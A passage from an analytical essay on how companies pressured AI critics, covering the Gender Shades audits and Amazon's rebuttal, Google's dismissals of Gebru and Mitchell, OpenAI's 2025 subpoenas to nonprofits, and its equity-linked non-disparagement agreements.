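By the late 2010s many important AI systems were commercial products, and outsiders could study them only by sending in data and looking at the results. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They ran the photographs through software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces by gender. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but the worst of them misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

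Deborah Raji, an engineering student at the University of Toronto, worked with Buolamwini on a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, apparently because of the public criticism. The follow-up also tested companies that the first study had not, including Amazon, which was marketing its Rekognition software to police forces. Rekognition made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified about 31 percent of darker-skinned women.

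Amazon went on the attack. Matt Wood, who was in charge of AI at its cloud-computing division, published a blog post in January 2019 that called the study misleading. He made three main objections:

- The study tested facial analysis (guessing an attribute such as gender), which is a different task from facial recognition (matching a face to an identity).
- Buolamwini and Raji had used an out-of-date version of Rekognition, and Amazon's own tests of the current version had found no significant differences between ethnic groups.
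- Amazon advised police to act only on matches that the software rated at least 99 percent certain.

The distinction between the two tasks is real, and newspaper readers could easily have missed it. A large error in one task does not prove a large error in the other, although it is a good reason to check. The advice about 99 percent certainty was irrelevant because it concerned matching faces, which the study had not tested. The objection about versions is the most revealing, because a company can update its product at any time and so can say of almost any outside audit that the results are out of date. It can then cite internal tests that nobody else can repeat, an advantage Newell and Simon did not have over Dreyfus.

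That spring dozens of AI researchers published an open letter defending the study and calling on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won a Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, who had been a principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division. Amazon's post had backfired slightly by drawing much more senior people into the argument. They could annoy Amazon without much risk, which was perhaps not true of two students.

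Amazon's post was pressure in the broad sense, since one of the world's richest companies was telling the public that two students had done bad work. Amazon is not known to have threatened to sue them or tried to damage their careers. It had a product to defend, which is enough to explain the post without assuming that Amazon wanted to frighten other auditors. Both women continued their work, and Buolamwini testified to Congress about facial recognition a few months later.

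In June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, which it later extended indefinitely. The announcement came about seventeen months after the audit, sixteen days after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and two days after IBM said it would leave the facial recognition business. Amazon said it wanted to give Congress time to pass rules, and did not mention the audit. The audit probably helped, because it gave campaigners specific findings to cite when the protests came, but it is unlikely to have been enough by itself.

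### Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Google

Gebru had meanwhile moved to Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led a team studying the ethics of AI. This gave them a view of the technology that few outside critics had. But Google, whose products they were studying, also paid their salaries and decided which papers they could publish.

In 2020 they and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper warned that large language models, the kind of system that now powers chatbots, took a great deal of energy to train, absorbed prejudice from huge collections of text that nobody had properly examined, and produced fluent output that readers would mistake for understanding. Google was building such models and already used one in its search engine.

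Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, told staff in an email that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, when the rules required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues answered that Google's researchers often broke the two-week rule without consequences. A reviewer might reasonably complain about missing research, but would normally ask for additions. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

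Gebru replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. If Google refused, she would agree a date to leave. At about the same time she emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising Google's record on diversity and telling colleagues to stop working on documents that changed nothing. In early December 2020 Google wrote that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

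People argued for weeks about which word was right, but the answer hardly matters to the question of pressure. Both accounts agree that she had offered to leave later, on an agreed date, and that Google chose to end her employment at once. Google said it acted immediately because of the email to her colleagues, which it considered unacceptable from a manager. By its own account, then, the company was responding to something she had said, though the email was about diversity and not language models. This is much firmer evidence of a link between speech and sanction than anything in Dreyfus's case, but it doesn't settle whether Google also meant to warn others.

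Mitchell's dismissal is less clear-cut. Google locked her out of her account in January 2021 and fired her in February. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell had reportedly been using a script to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Most large companies would discipline someone who took confidential files, whatever the motive. But an employee who thinks the company has mistreated a colleague may have no other way to prove it, so rules against taking documents will tend to penalize such people.

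If Google hoped to keep the paper quiet, it failed. The paper made international news three months before it was published in March 2021, which is rare for academic work. About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 outsiders signed a letter protesting at Gebru's treatment. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised to staff for the way the episode had led some of them to doubt their place at the company. Researchers have since cited the paper thousands of times, and in January 2024 the American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. It is impossible to say how much of this later attention resulted from Google's actions, because ChatGPT's arrival would have drawn attention to any early critique of language models.

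Gebru founded her own research institute with money from charitable foundations, and Mitchell joined the AI company Hugging Face. Both spoke freely about Google after they left, whereas OpenAI's exit agreements later discouraged some of its former employees from speaking freely about it. But Gebru and Mitchell had lost their positions inside a leading AI company, where they might have learned about Google's later models or persuaded the company to make changes.

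Less famous people at Google reacted differently. The published version of *Stochastic Parrots* lists four authors, one of them as "Shmargaret Shmitchell." According to its acknowledgements, other contributors removed their names because their employer required it. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had begun an extra round of review for papers on sensitive topics, and that in at least three cases it had asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light. One request was to "strike a positive tone." Those researchers kept their jobs, and readers of the papers could not have known that anything was missing.

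## A documented case: OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits in 2025

OpenAI's subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits in 2025 are much better documented than these older disputes. Several recipients told reporters what they had received. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then published the company's demands to two of the groups, evidently expecting them to support his side. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reprinted much of this material and attacked it line by line. Nobody has published what OpenAI's executives and lawyers wrote to one another when they chose the recipients.

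### How a third-party subpoena works

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side may demand evidence from the other and from outsiders, a process called discovery. In federal cases, demands on outsiders are made by subpoena under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois reproduces with the drafters' notes in *Rule 45. Subpoena*. A lawyer for either side can write and sign a subpoena without asking a judge. The lawyer must first give the other side a copy, and any adult outside the case may then deliver it. Lawyers once needed a court's permission for some of these demands, but the drafters dropped the requirement in 1946 as "unnecessary and oppressive on both counsel and court."

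The sender must take reasonable steps to spare the recipient undue burden or expense, and a court can make a sender who fails to do so pay the recipient's lost earnings and legal fees. But a judge normally looks at the subpoena only if somebody complains. The recipient of a demand for documents can respond in several ways:

- Comply. This means searching emails, texts and files, and usually paying a lawyer to check them before handing them over. It avoids a fight, but the sender gets the documents.
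- Object in writing, within 14 days or by the deadline for compliance if that is sooner. This may take a lawyer only a few hours.
- Negotiate a narrower search. The cost depends on how long the lawyers argue.
- File a motion to quash. This is expensive, because the recipient now has a court case of its own, but the judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden.

Ignoring the subpoena is the one really bad choice, because a court can hold the recipient in contempt.

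For a small group, objecting is usually the best option. A recipient who objects in time doesn't have to produce anything unless a court orders it, according to Potter Anderson's *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court*. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP) advises recipients to object within the 14-day limit because the sender then has to go to court to get the documents.

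If the sender goes to court and wins, the judge must protect a recipient who is not a party to the lawsuit from significant expense. According to a document from the U.S. Courts, many courts count lawyers' fees for reviewing the documents as part of that expense, though their decisions are inconsistent. The protection technically starts only once the recipient has objected and the sender has gone to court, so a group that hands over its files without objecting may have to pay the full cost.

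Subpoenas for testimony are harsher because a letter of objection does not excuse the recipient, who must either appear or file a motion to quash.

### From Musk's lawsuit to the October disclosures

Elon Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2024 he sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. That December, Encode filed a brief supporting the lawsuit, arguing that stopping OpenAI's restructuring would be in the public interest. Delaware's attorney general also filed a brief in the case.

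In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, which turned them down. On April 9, OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing Musk of harassing it (OpenAI, 2025). The judge let these claims go ahead in August (Sophia, 2025, *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*). The counterclaims gave OpenAI a legal reason to ask outsiders about Musk, because it could look for evidence that other people had helped him harass the company.

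OpenAI also had some grounds for suspecting that others were helping Musk. It had learned that he approached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about financing the bid. According to court documents cited by Fortune (2026), neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed a letter of intent.

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) seems to have been one of the first nonprofits OpenAI targeted. CANI supported AB 501, a California bill that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring. By July, OpenAI had tried to subpoena CANI and had complained to the state's political ethics regulator, alleging that the group had broken lobbying laws and hidden ties to Musk, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). One of OpenAI's clues was that a company called Tesla Place, LLC owned the house where CANI's chair lived. According to The Decoder, the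 owners were an elderly couple who had named the company after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, in early August, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) describes two subpoenas, one to Encode and one to Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy knocked as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin was so surprised that he gave the deputy a fist bump and told him to have a good night.

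On August 19 a man knocked on Tyler Johnston's door in Oklahoma with legal papers. Johnston was travelling in California and found out when his roommate texted him. The man worked for a firm called Smoking Gun Investigations, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). Johnston and his group, The Midas Project, later each received a 15-page subpoena by email.

Five other nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas by October 20:

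- CANI.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI). OpenAI subpoenaed its president, Max Tegmark, in August and the institute itself on October 2.
- Ekō, a consumer group that campaigns against large companies and gets most of its money from small online donations.
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST).
- The San Francisco Foundation, a charity that had led a petition asking California's attorney general to block the restructuring.

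There may have been others that said nothing.

Calvin told the San Francisco Standard about his subpoena in September, but the blogger thezvi understood from the early coverage that OpenAI had asked only about links to Musk and Zuckerberg. Calvin had held back the other details because, he told Goldman, he did not want SB 53 to become a story about a fight between Encode and OpenAI. On October 10, after Newsom had signed the bill and an OpenAI executive had claimed credit for improving it, Calvin published a long thread on X accusing OpenAI of intimidation. Johnston gave his own account the same day, and Kwon responded to both of them.

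### What OpenAI asked for

| Subject of the request | Known recipients | Limited to Musk or another named party? |
|---|---|---|
| Links to Musk, Meta or Zuckerberg | Encode, The Midas Project, San Francisco Foundation, among others | Yes |
| Musk's February 2025 bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | Encode | No, but limited to bids |
| The identity of every funder, with amounts and dates | Encode, The Midas Project, Ekō, LASST | No |
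| All documents on OpenAI's governance or structure | Encode, The Midas Project, Ekō, LASST, San Francisco Foundation | No |
| All documents on SB 53 | Encode | No |
| All documents on SB 1047 and AB 501 | LASST | No |

Six of the nine requests to Encode concerned Musk, Meta, FLI or a bid for OpenAI. Encode says it has never spoken to Musk or taken his money, so the questions about him should have been easy to answer. The questions about FLI were probably harder, because FLI helps fund Encode and the two groups may well have discussed OpenAI.

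The remaining three requests were much broader. One was for documents "sufficient to show" all of Encode's funders. A simple list might have been enough, but it would have exposed every donor to the company Encode was criticising. Another covered everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance and any possible change to it. Thezvi considered this request pointless because OpenAI already had its own governance records, but it also covered critics' emails about the restructuring, which OpenAI did not have. Those emails could have revealed whom the critics were talking to and what they planned to do next.

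The same request would have covered most of The Midas Project's recent work. The group had co-published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed, and organised an open letter with more than 10,000 signatures. Field writes that the report drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and that the group held private information about the letter's signatories. Johnston said OpenAI was in practice asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring.

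Calvin objected most to the request for all documents about "SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI." The request included documents about any involvement by Musk but was not limited to them. It would have covered an email to a state senator about the bill's whistleblower protections, even if the email had no connection to Musk.

### OpenAI's explanation

Kwon defended the subpoena by pointing to Musk's lawsuit. He wrote that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that Encode had been one of the first outside groups to support Musk in court. He said a safety group siding with Musk raised "legitimate questions about what is going on." OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors, and Kwon complained that the group had not fully disclosed its funding. He called the subpoena a routine step that assigned no fault and carried no penalty,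 and said that if Encode had nothing relevant, it could simply reply saying so.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, answered that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding, that nonprofits often file such briefs, and that subpoenaing them for doing so is "HIGHLY unusual." Page had collaborated with several of the recipients and was hardly neutral. But Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered similar cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving this way.

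The brief could not explain the other subpoenas, since according to Page, The Midas Project, Ekō and LASST had filed nothing in the case. Kwon gave a broader reason for subpoenaing groups like these. He said that several organisations, some of them "suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project," had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them. The Midas Project was in fact well over a year old. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, said that most people in AI safety were sceptical of the restructuring. If he is right, a safety group's opposition to it is very weak evidence that Musk was behind the group.

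Kwon defended the word "all" more convincingly. He said lawyers routinely start with a broad demand, the other side objects, and the two negotiate over what the other side will produce. Discovery often works that way. But Calvin says OpenAI never replied to Encode's written objection, so there seems to have been little negotiation. Kwon says the lawyers had civil exchanges, in which Calvin's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to respond on the rest. Both accounts could be true if these exchanges took place before or alongside the objection.

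Calvin and Johnston both emphasized the knock at the door, but it is little evidence of OpenAI's motives, since someone has to deliver any subpoena. Kwon said that the law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often moonlight as process servers, and that the server had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. The personal subpoenas are harder to assess. Calvin thought that OpenAI could have sent its questions about Musk to Encode's office without subpoenaing him personally. A lawyer might reply that a group can't always hand over what is on an employee's own phone.

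Ray Seilie, a litigator who was not involved, thought OpenAI was probably sincere. He told NBC News that if OpenAI had wanted to harass Calvin, it could have demanded a full day of testimony under oath as well as documents. Belanger (2025) reports his remark alongside the recipients' complaints in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. Seilie has a point, especially since Calvin could not have stopped a demand for testimony with a letter. But a company may intend to frighten someone without using its harshest option.

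In fairness to OpenAI, Musk's side was also persistent in serving subpoenas in this lawsuit. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that it sent process servers and investigators after OpenAI's former interim chief executive 11 times before a judge let it use Federal Express. But she had her own security staff and had been at the centre of the events in dispute, whereas Johnston's group had brought in less than $75,000 the year before.

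### Relevance, burden and the court's reaction

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit, particularly when the suspected links were so speculative. Page, a critic of OpenAI, nevertheless thought the harassment counterclaims gave the company a right to ask outsiders about Musk, provided its requests were narrow and well founded. That seems right, because it would have helped OpenAI's case if Musk had secretly paid for a campaign against the company. But this does little to justify asking for every document about a state bill.

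Grimmelmann's objection to the burden is stronger. The groups would have to pay for extensive searches if they complied and for a court fight if they moved to quash. He thought this might be an appropriate way for two giant companies to treat each other, but called it "really oppressive" towards nonprofits. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

Two of the groups had already given OpenAI the information it said it wanted about ties to Musk. Ekō had written to the company that small donations supplied over 70 percent of its funds and that it had run several campaigns against Musk in the past year, including one that put up a Times Square billboard showing him in a crown. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said her organisation had told OpenAI's representatives at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. OpenAI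 did not have to take their word for it, since a group secretly working for Musk would also have denied it. But Ekō was very unlikely to be a front for Musk, because it was publicly trying to get him fired from his government job.

In late July, District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers criticised both sides in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and threw out 16 of OpenAI's defences, according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025). In August, OpenAI asked for an order forcing Meta to produce documents about Musk's bid and any restructuring of OpenAI. Musk's lawyers called OpenAI's discovery "expansive" and irrelevant to the current phase of the case, Malay Mail (2025) reported, and OpenAI's lawyers asked the judge to reject that argument.

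At the end of August, a magistrate judge ruled against OpenAI, postponing discovery about Musk's bid and any part that Meta and Zuckerberg had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The court had earlier allowed some of this discovery but reconsidered after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening."

Calvin cited the court's criticism in his thread, and thezvi treated it as a judgment on OpenAI's requests to Encode. That reading goes too far, because the argument before the court was about Musk's bid and Meta, and the judge did not rule on whether a nonprofit had to hand over its emails about SB 53. The remark does show that an impartial judge found OpenAI's discovery too broad at a time when the company was also subpoenaing its critics.

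### Joshua Achiam's dissent

Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Within hours of Calvin's thread, Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and commended Calvin for speaking up. He said the views were his own and left aside the merits of SB 53. He wrote that Musk was "certainly out to get us," but that OpenAI could fight him on the basis of what was already public and must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one."

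Achiam compared the subpoenas to an earlier scandal over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, contract terms that forbade former employees to criticise the company. He thought that scandal was worse, and that OpenAI had then recognised its mistake and corrected it. He concluded that the company could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to "put the little guy in our crosshairs." He also thought that power goes wrong through many small borderline choices that nobody objects to.

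Achiam never said that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, though people have sometimes cited him as confirming Calvin's accusation. He may have known no more about the subpoenas than the public did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company had known about them. Achiam's posts are better evidence of what it is like to criticise OpenAI from inside. Kwon had written that employees were free to disagree with the company about regulation, yet Achiam, a senior employee who described his job as something like a "public advocate," still thought he might be risking his career. In thezvi's opinion, this reflected an ordinary and reasonable expectation that employees won't discuss a company's embarrassing internal matters in public without permission.

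### What became of the subpoenas and the lawsuit

Encode refused to hand over its private communications. Calvin told Goldman that two months after serving the subpoenas, OpenAI had still not responded. Lawyers and other recipients told Johnston that the requests were unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything. By late October he had not handed over the full set of documents. Kwon wrote on X that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, but that "Discovery is now closed, and that's that."

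No court is known to have ruled on the nonprofits' subpoenas, and OpenAI is not known to have asked one to enforce them. When Meta objected to its subpoena in July, by contrast, OpenAI went to court, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI lawyers question Meta’s role in Elon Musk’s $97B takeover bid*. The magistrate judge ruled against OpenAI on Meta within weeks of the subpoenas to Calvin and Johnston. After that ruling, a sensible lawyer would have expected to lose a fight over a small charity's emails and would probably have advised against starting one. The difference in treatment therefore doesn't by itself show that OpenAI wanted Meta's documents but only wanted to bother the nonprofits.

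Musk's claims went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. According to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), he had missed a three-year limit, and the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The jury was advisory, but OPB reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, according to PBS.

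By then no evidence had become public that Musk had funded or directed any of the seven groups' campaigns against OpenAI. His early grants to FLI were always public and long predated the lawsuit. The trial did not really test OpenAI's suspicion, though. The jury was considering Musk's claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Local News Matters. A hidden payment to a nonprofit would have mattered mainly to OpenAI's own claim that Musk was harassing it. OpenAI also never got most of the documents it requested. The suspicion remains unsupported, but nobody has conclusively disproved it.

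### What the subpoenas cost

None of the recipients has published a legal bill or a count of staff hours, so the total cost is unknown. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it "thousands, or tens of thousands, of dollars." A $20,000 bill would have used up more than a quarter of The Midas Project's income from the previous year. One of Encode's three full-time employees spent part of the last weeks of the SB 53 negotiations dealing with a subpoena about the bill. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

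The best-documented harm is to The Midas Project's ability to get insurance. After the subpoenas, Johnston looked for a policy that would cover legal costs, and every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. He suggested on X that making a group uninsurable could be another way to constrain its speech.

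Anyone who first looks for legal insurance after receiving a legal demand is likely to have trouble finding it, whoever sent the demand. According to Belanger, insurers refused to cover the group because of news coverage, so publicity about the dispute may also have hurt its chances. If so, small critics who publish a subpoena may attract support and warn others, but they may also make it harder to get insurance. Nothing suggests that OpenAI foresaw any of this.

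### Purpose and effect

The subpoenas certainly put pressure on their recipients, but it is less clear that they were meant to intimidate, because at least three other motives could explain them. OpenAI may have believed that Musk was behind its critics. Its lawyers may have asked for far too much without much supervision, which Lee thought plausible. Or OpenAI may have wanted to find out what its political opponents were doing. Bell suspected this last motive and called the San Francisco Foundation's subpoena a "fishing expedition" to learn the foundation's strategy on the restructuring.

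Genuine suspicion explains the questions about Musk and Meta, and perhaps those about funders, but it doesn't explain the questions about legislation nearly as well. OpenAI asked Encode about SB 53, which Encode had sponsored, and LASST about SB 1047 and AB 501. It asked The Midas Project about no bill, which Kwon cited in the company's defence. But standard requests would have been much the same for every group. Somebody seems to have adapted these to each group's political work, which also makes careless lawyers a less convincing explanation. Musk had publicly endorsed SB 1047, so OpenAI might have had some reason to look for his influence there, but it could have asked only for communications with him or his associates about the bill.

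OpenAI therefore most likely sent the subpoenas out of both real suspicion about Musk and curiosity about the critics' lobbying. It may also have wanted to frighten the critics. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, which had not received a subpoena, said that OpenAI's behaviour was "100 percent intended to intimidate," but the public evidence does not justify that much confidence. Kwon took responsibility for the demands once they were public and refused to apologise, but this doesn't settle the question of motive either, because executives often defend decisions they didn't make.

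The subpoenas had little immediate effect on the best-known recipients. Encode kept working on SB 53, which became law. Calvin delayed his full account by about two months, but he said this was to protect the bill, so it looks more like political judgement than a chilling effect. Johnston wrote that the tactic had not worked on him, but might have if he had been "just a bit more green, or a bit more easily intimidated."

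The people who had confided in these groups may have had more to fear. A former OpenAI employee who spoke to The Midas Project in confidence in the spring of 2025 learned that autumn that OpenAI had demanded records of such conversations. Johnston's refusal may have reassured that person, but the next potential source could reasonably wonder whether another small group could refuse. Nobody knows how many people decided not to talk. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit and foundation leaders were unsettled by OpenAI, but this doesn't show that those leaders kept silent.

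The subpoenas also drew attention away from who would control OpenAI's charitable assets, which Bell considered the real issue. Bell complained to Field that the public was getting "a story about the subpoenas" instead. Musk may have gained the largest audience from the affair. He reposted a former board member's criticism of OpenAI's tactics and added that the company "was built on a lie." His post drew almost 30 million views, compared with about 570,000 for Achiam's first post.

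## Contracts, dismissals and funding: evidence from inside and around AI companies

OpenAI's contracts with departing staff are much better documented than its reasons for sending the subpoenas, because former employees gave copies to the news site Vox. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement that included a promise not to criticise the company.

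### How the exit agreements worked

AI startups pay their staff partly in equity, a share in the ownership of the company. It usually vests in stages over several years, and employees think of vested equity as already theirs. Vox published an OpenAI termination letter that required departing employees to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity. The termination papers also contained a non-disparagement agreement. According to Vox's description, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the agreement banned criticism for life, and even admitting that it existed would violate it.

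A company that wants such a promise normally pays for it, for instance with severance. OpenAI offered people only what they had already earned. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer and make a decision that could involve millions of dollars. When one person asked for another week, OpenAI refused. When another asked for two weeks, OpenAI said that not signing could affect their equity and that the company was "doing things by the book."

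One departing employee hired a lawyer and still refused to sign the exit agreement. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his equity and told him instead that he would be unable to sell it. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees can usually sell only in tender offers, which are occasional sales the company arranges. A former employee excluded from every tender offer might be a millionaire on paper and never receive the money, while OpenAI could truthfully say it had taken nothing back. The company told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change.

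Most departing employees signed the agreement. Because it was secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who did not criticize OpenAI was content or bound by contract. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced AI, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when people asked why, as thezvi recorded in *OpenAI Exodus*. In 2025 he was one of the twelve former employees who asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. His "no comment" in 2024 is consistent with being bound by such a contract, but he may have had other reasons for it.

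### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI's governance research team in April 2024 and did not sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity he risked at about $2 million. In a thread started by simeon_c on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. When asked, he confirmed that this meant the family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up.

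He said he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company in future, but that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and was "a bit scared of media attention." This uncertainty made the offer so effective, because leavers had to weigh a large and apparently certain loss against the right to say things they had not thought of yet. The offer might not have swayed somebody with a scandal to reveal, but it gave people with vague doubts a strong reason to sign, and those doubts might have become useful criticism a year later.

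Even Kokotajlo was not entirely free to speak, since he had accepted confidentiality terms when he joined. Such terms are easier to defend than non-disparagement agreements, because they protect information that a company has some reason to keep private, rather than also restricting opinions about facts that everyone knows. One participant in the thread had signed three OpenAI confidentiality agreements, for a month's work, an event and a talk, and thought them perfectly reasonable. Another had met many people who seemed constrained by confidentiality terms alone, and who avoided the legal uncertainty by saying almost nothing about the company.

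### The apology and the signatures

The day after Vox's first report, Sam Altman apologised on X. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, who later defended the subpoenas, told staff that the provision dated from 2019. He said the team had noticed it about a month earlier and that he was to blame for the delay.

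Vox then published documents that made the apology look worse. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, they suggested that Altman had known after all. He had signed the 2023 incorporation papers of the company that holds employees' equity, which gave OpenAI sweeping power over what former staff owned. Chief executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them, so his signature is only moderate evidence that he knew how OpenAI was using that power. Kwon's signature is stronger evidence, because the termination letter he signed stated the condition in one plain sentence.

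Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a declaration attached to the former employees' brief that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov now works for Anthropic, which might make readers suspicious, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation.

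On May 23, 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, including Kokotajlo's, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release former employees already bound by it, unless the clause was mutual. A mutual clause also stops the company from criticising the former employee, so some may have wanted to keep theirs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the release covered "a majority" of former staff, and there is no public list of the rest.

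This is the most direct evidence about AI critics, because a clause that forbids criticism exists to prevent it, while the purpose of the subpoenas has to be inferred. OpenAI's lawyers may have copied the clause from a template in 2019 without considering public debate about AI, but by 2024 the company was pressing individual people to sign it by a deadline. I think Joshua Achiam was right to consider this worse than the subpoenas. OpenAI never carried out the threat, and doing so would have been a public relations disaster. But departing employees could not count on that, and the threat could deter them as long as they believed it. How much criticism it prevented is unknown.

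Anthropic, like OpenAI, used non-disparagement clauses. In the summer of 2024 one of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged on LessWrong that the company had routinely put them in its severance agreements, and said it had begun to remove them. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

### Three disputed cases

Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board in October 2023 when she and two colleagues at a Georgetown University research centre published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. It criticised the way OpenAI had released ChatGPT and praised Anthropic for holding back a similar product. Altman complained to Toner that the paper could hurt OpenAI while a federal regulator was investigating it. Toner defended the paper as academic work. She has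 since said that Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. Altman has said only that he believed a former board member was harming OpenAI and that he should have handled the matter with more grace.

Toner sat on the board of a nonprofit whose purpose was to make sure that AI benefited humanity, and she could hardly do that job if she had to avoid criticising the company. Directors do owe some loyalty to their organisation, though, and most companies would object if one praised a competitor in print. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, but he was back within days, and Toner then left the board. People sometimes attribute these events to the paper, but Toner doesn't. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that at the 2026 trial she testified to a pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight.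 She said that this pattern, and no single act, had led to the firing (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). The quarrel over the paper is good evidence that Altman put pressure on a critic but weak evidence about why she lost her seat.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's safety research until the company fired him in April 2024. In *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, thezvi set out Aschenbrenner's account, with a warning that it was only one side of the story:

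1. Aschenbrenner wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was very poor.
2. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to the board, and the company reprimanded him for it.
3. OpenAI later went looking for a reason to dismiss him, and settled on a leak.
4. The document he had supposedly leaked contained nothing confidential, and sharing it was normal at the company.

He also said he had declined to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign after it fired Altman. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. It also disputed his description of the incident, saying it had dealt with the matter and reported it to the board before he joined.

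In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that this in itself discourages remaining employees from speaking up. A company that had dismissed somebody for good reason would also struggle to prove it without publishing confidential complaints.

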